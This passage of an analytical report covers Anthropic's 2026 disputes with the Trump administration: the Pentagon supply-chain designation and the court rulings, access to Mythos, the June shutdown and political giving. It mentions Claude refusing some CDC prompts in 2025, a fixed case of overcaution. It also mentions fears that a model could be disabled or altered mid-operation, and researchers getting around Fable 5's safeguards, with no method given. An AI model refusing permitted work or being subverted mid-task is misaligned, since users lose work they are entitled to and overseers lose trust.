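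Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue, Section 3252 of the military code, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon deploys it and that the model does not change by itself. An update requires training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it.

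The government then backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

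The D.C. Circuit was more favorable to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

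The law in that case was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader than Section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work as needed, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". The company can't alter a model already in use, but the Pentagon will need newer ones, and Anthropic decides through training how they behave. Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

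Katsas had a point about future models, because a company that trains a model has power over what the model will refuse to do, and testing may not reveal every refusal in advance. The government could also cite a case from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

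His reading is too broad. Every AI company shapes its models through training, so a defense secretary could use the same reasoning against almost any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deceptive conduct, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

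The judges also disagreed about motive. The evidence supports Katsas on the trigger, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract clause before he acted. Lin better explains the scale of the punishment. A dispute over military terms doesn't explain why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor couldn't buy it for unrelated work.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law she applied. So one designation is void, while the other still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

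The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

### Who could use Mythos

While government lawyers were defending the designation, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered the model to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it soon afterward. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems a month earlier. Lin thought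 this interest in Mythos was hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

In April the Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to about 120. Officials were concerned about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic denied that capacity was a problem.

Giving more organizations access creates a security risk because attackers could also use a model that helps defenders find and fix software weaknesses. Each new organization is another place where someone could misuse the model or steal credentials. But limiting access also leaves more organizations without the tool when attackers eventually get something similar. Which risk is greater depends on how well the added organizations protect their access and how soon competing models catch up.

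The dispute over capacity is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic knew its own computing supply better than the White House did, but it also had a commercial reason to say it could serve more customers. If the officials were right, new users could have slowed the service for existing ones, including government agencies. The government would then have been competing with other customers for a scarce product while also being responsible for public safety.

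### The June shutdown

By June the administration had gone beyond opposing wider access. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to prevent help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other things. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

Trump agreed there was a problem, and his team quickly imposed export controls. The controls concerned foreign access, but Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Both models stayed offline until July 1.

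Ramkumar said in a June 16 PBS NewsHour segment by Sy and Hudgins that the shutdown was the first known case in which the government had in effect told a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off. He also reported that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon findings considered the step an "overreaction", because other models could do some of the same things. Dozens of researchers and technology workers made a similar complaint in an open letter, arguing that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

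The experts' argument is strong if the other models were comparable, because attackers could have switched to one of them, while defenders who relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight. But a way around the safeguards of a more capable model may be more dangerous than the same weakness in a less capable one. As Ramkumar pointed out, the public knew few specifics about what Amazon had found, so outsiders couldn't settle the question.

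Ramkumar left open whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or at all of the most advanced American models. Anthropic's months of fighting with the Pentagon made it plausible that the company was the target, as did the experts' claim that other companies' models had similar abilities. But Ramkumar also described a policy change that had begun before June 12, which supported the broader explanation. He said the administration had mostly left AI companies alone until the release of Mythos. A couple of weeks before the shutdown, Trump had signed an executive order giving national security and cybersecurity officials a much larger role in examining models before release.

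Later events support the broader explanation, at least partly. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). So the administration was willing to restrict a company it had better relations with. But it used legal force against Anthropic, while it made a request to OpenAI. The difference might reflect hostility, or just that Fable 5 was already on the market when officials became alarmed.

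Ramkumar concluded on PBS that the government would be "much more involved" in governing AI, and that has held up well. Trump's order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Lawfare analysis still called the result licensing in practice, since a company that releases a model without the government's approval now has reason to fear an order like the one Anthropic received. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

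## Political giving and attempts to repair relations

Sacks criticized Anthropic partly over its associates and their money. Kahn (2026) recounts in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Sacks accused the company of being run by "committed leftists" and tied it to wealthy Democrats and effective altruists. His evidence was mostly the company's associations. When Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic in October 2025, Sacks replied on X that this was all anyone needed to know.

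The founders' own politics are better documented. Dario Amodei backed Harris in 2024. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, donated to Harris's campaign and early in her career worked for Hillary Clinton. None of this shows that Democratic donors influence the company's policies. Anthropic's own political spending, which began in 2026, is easier to check.

### The $20 million gift

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that can do some election work and doesn't have to name its donors. Republican and Democratic strategists founded it and run it together. According to Anthropic (2026), both it and the group support transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group also opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.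 Anthropic had already fought the White House over preemption and chips, so the gift was bound to look hostile to the White House, whichever party benefited.

Public First Action has three affiliated super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is bipartisan. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the partisan PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

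Most news outlets assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaigns. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the money as support for candidates and named Marsha Blackburn among those the group was backing. Blackburn, the Republican senator who abandoned the compromise on the moratorium, was running for governor of Tennessee.

That assumption was wrong. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the group from using its gift to influence federal elections. An Anthropic spokesperson disclosed this in April, only after Transformer asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors. In July the company gave another $20 million, and Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state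 or local office. The July wording is broader than April's, which would have allowed the group to use the gift to help Blackburn, who was running for state office.

The money can still pay for advertising about AI policy, which sometimes closely resembles campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", a Democrat, and urged people to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may count as education because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

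Anthropic's gifts can also help with elections indirectly. Tax rules forbid a group like Public First to make election work its primary activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on elections. So each dollar Anthropic gives for education lets the group spend more of other donors' money on elections. Transformer thought the restriction might make Public First a "paper tiger", but the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given about a quarter of that.

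### Which candidates benefited

Campaign finance filings for the second quarter of 2026 show that most of the money went to the Democratic side. The bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million more from Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy spent heavily on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who supports AI safety rules and who lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher.

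Sacks could fairly cite those filings, but they are a poor guide to the whole year because they cover a single quarter that included an expensive Democratic contest. In July Public First Action announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It also ran ads for Donalds, a candidate in the Florida governor's race, citing his apparent opposition to preemption. The group evidently supports politicians of either party who agree with it on AI.

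Leading the Future, the main super PAC on the other side, works in much the same way. It started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and a position on regulation close to Sacks's, Fortune (2025) reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). They and their firm supplied all $25 million that it raised in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April, Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. In the second quarter, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

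Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is behind two separate contributions of $25 million. One went to Leading the Future, according to the campaign finance tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. That gift promotes a policy on AI, and politicians of either party can benefit. Brockman and his wife Anna gave the other to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and Kahn calls Brockman its largest single donor. Nothing in Anthropic's giving resembles this second gift. The ban on contributions by contractors doesn't explain the difference, because executives may give their own money, as Amodei did.

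The AI industry's political spending achieved less than its donors probably hoped. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The AI super PACs' largest bet of the general election failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many of those Republicans might have lost whatever they thought about AI.

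### Meetings, hires and an offer to 1789 Capital

Anthropic tried to improve relations with the White House throughout this period. Amodei's conciliatory statement in October 2025 was an early attempt, and he joined Trump on a trip to Japan that fall. The Journal's profile left unclear why Amodei missed the White House dinner that September, but Kahn reports that he was not invited.

On December 4, 2025, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington. Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that they discussed AI policy and export controls. Amodei said he shared the goal of America and its allies winning the AI race. A spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive", but a week later Trump signed the order against state AI laws.

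The company also recruited people Trump's circle might trust. On February 13, 2026, it appointed Chris Liddell to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Liddell had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, joined the company's national security advisory board, and Anthropic put Anthony Cimino, a former Republican congressional aide, in charge of federal affairs. These people could get Trump's circle to listen to the company, but Liddell's appointment came only a day after the $20 million gift and two weeks before Trump told agencies to stop using Claude.

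Around the same time, Anthropic approached 1789 Capital, an investment firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., about joining its $30 billion funding round. Schneider, Robinson and colleagues say in *Anthropic v DoW* that the Journal reported the approach, and people familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Anthropic had explored such an investment. The investment would have given the president's son a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Schneider, the podcast's host, called the approach an attempt to "kiss the ring".

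The firm declined, citing Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026). If these accounts are right, they weaken Kahn's claim that Anthropic refused to appease the White House, because the company was willing to try, at least through an investment. Still, a company raising $30 billion talks to many investors, so the approach alone doesn't prove a political motive.

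### The April thaw

The dispute with the Pentagon made repairing relations more urgent, and Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm well connected to Trump's circle. Anthropic's Mythos model probably helped more than the lobbyists did, because its ability to find weaknesses in software gave officials outside the Pentagon a reason to want a deal. A source close to the talks said it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026).

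On April 17 Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the government's other dealings with the company. Bessent's department was interested in Mythos because hackers with a similar tool might break into the financial system. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, one official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another complained that the company was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government".

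Four days later Trump told CNBC, "I think we'll get along with them just fine," according to AFP's *Trump hints at thaw with AI firm Anthropic* (2026). The meeting improved the tone and opened a channel to the White House, but it did not settle the Pentagon dispute or who could have Mythos. In early June, a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express (2026) still described signs of easing tensions in parts of the government, but the export controls followed within a week.

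### Tom Brown takes over

Before the administration imposed those controls, it asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he refused. According to Kahn, Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei he was making "a bad decision". Unnamed officials described Amodei as arrogant and hard to reach. Anthropic replied that he was on the phone within an hour and fifteen minutes of the White House's call.

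A White House official said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated", but that Anthropic had communicated badly in both cases. Officials also disliked the company's choice of Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, to review Amazon's findings. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, mocked the choice on X because Moussouris's profile photo showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. The hat evidently mattered to people Anthropic needed to persuade, although it had no bearing on whether she was right about the risk. Budowich leads a political group that planned to spend $100 million on AI issues, according to Transformer.

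Anthropic first sent technical staff to Washington, including the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It then put Tom Brown, a co-founder who runs its computing supply, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, in charge of the negotiations, and Amodei stepped back. Heck had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. Axios (2026) reported on June 19 that Trump said he might have considered Anthropic a security threat a week earlier, but "not now".

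Two weeks after the shutdown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Brown that dozens of trusted companies and government partners could use Mythos 5 again. The Journal saw the letter, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The company was also working with officials and other technology companies on a common way to judge the severity of safeguard breaches.

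These talks achieved more than any earlier attempt. Brown had several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) calls him instrumental in repairing the relationship. His friendlier manner may have helped, but Anthropic also changed the product that had alarmed the government.

In September, Brown appeared beside Lutnick at a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina and praised a post by Trump in favor of data centers. Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

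### The campaign against Amodei and the September dinner

The goodwill didn't extend to all of Trump's allies. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts, one of which named Amodei. Later that month, a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the government began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy, as they report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*.

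The adviser blamed effective altruism for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. The Amodeis do have a connection to the movement, since Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety. But she has said she does not identify with the label, and Dario has said he isn't a member. The memo also covers abortion and veganism without directly tying either to Dario, which suggests its author mainly wanted to make him look alien to conservatives.

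A senior official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic had asked about a meeting with Trump months earlier, the White House advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for him. Opponents sent a second document to the White House just before Trump and Amodei finally met. Its unknown author accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", according to *Let’s go and let’s win* (Constantin, 2026).

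Amodei and Trump had their first one-on-one meeting over dinner at the White House on September 27, two days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Trump said beforehand that they would discuss the slowdown, and added, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'" CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) also noted that Trump had rejected Amodei's call for safeguards on the industry. The dinner gave Amodei the private hearing that officials had once advised against, but there is no sign that he changed Trump's mind.

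In December 2026, Anthropic's relations with the administration varied by department. Its models were back on the market and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had vouched for the company, but the Pentagon's remaining designation was still in force while Anthropic sought a rehearing. Lutnick's endorsement came before the essay on slowing AI, so it is weak evidence of the White House's attitude by winter. Anthropic had reason to expect more help from Congress, where Democrats were about to take control, but they could not order the Pentagon to reconcile with the company.

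### Courtship or substance

Amodei's leaked message to employees in March gave both explanations. One, he wrote, was that Anthropic hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", while OpenAI's leaders had. He later apologized for the message's tone. Kahn thinks Amodei's diagnosis is probably correct. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative who lobbies for AI regulation, told Kahn that Anthropic had probably underestimated how much relationships and money matter in Washington.

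Meta is the best example of what a company can gain by courting Trump. Trump had called its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a criminal. Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, put the Trump ally Dana White on Meta's board and loosened the company's content moderation, adopting a "community notes" system. Meta then avoided the kind of attacks Anthropic received. But Zuckerberg failed to get the government to drop its antitrust case, which was what he wanted most.

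Part of the disagreement also began before Anthropic could court or snub the second Trump administration. Sacks warned in 2023 that leading AI companies would seek rules only they could meet, and JD Vance, then a senator, made a similar argument in July 2024. The Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept its "all lawful uses" clause. OpenAI accepted similar language, so Brockman's money alone can't explain its easier treatment. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 despite that money.

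The September campaign is better evidence that personal politics mattered. Trump's allies targeted Amodei, although Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slowing AI development. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics made him an easy target. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei had also spent a year fighting the administration over other issues.

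Disagreements about regulation and military use explain why the conflict started and why hiring Republicans didn't end it. Anthropic's lack of political friends better explains why officials treated a contract dispute as a matter of loyalty and why a reviewer's hat became an issue. Anthropic could have courted Trump harder, but Steinhauser pointed out that this would have had a downside, because many of its employees, and the customers who switched to Claude after the Pentagon dispute, liked the company partly for refusing to give in.
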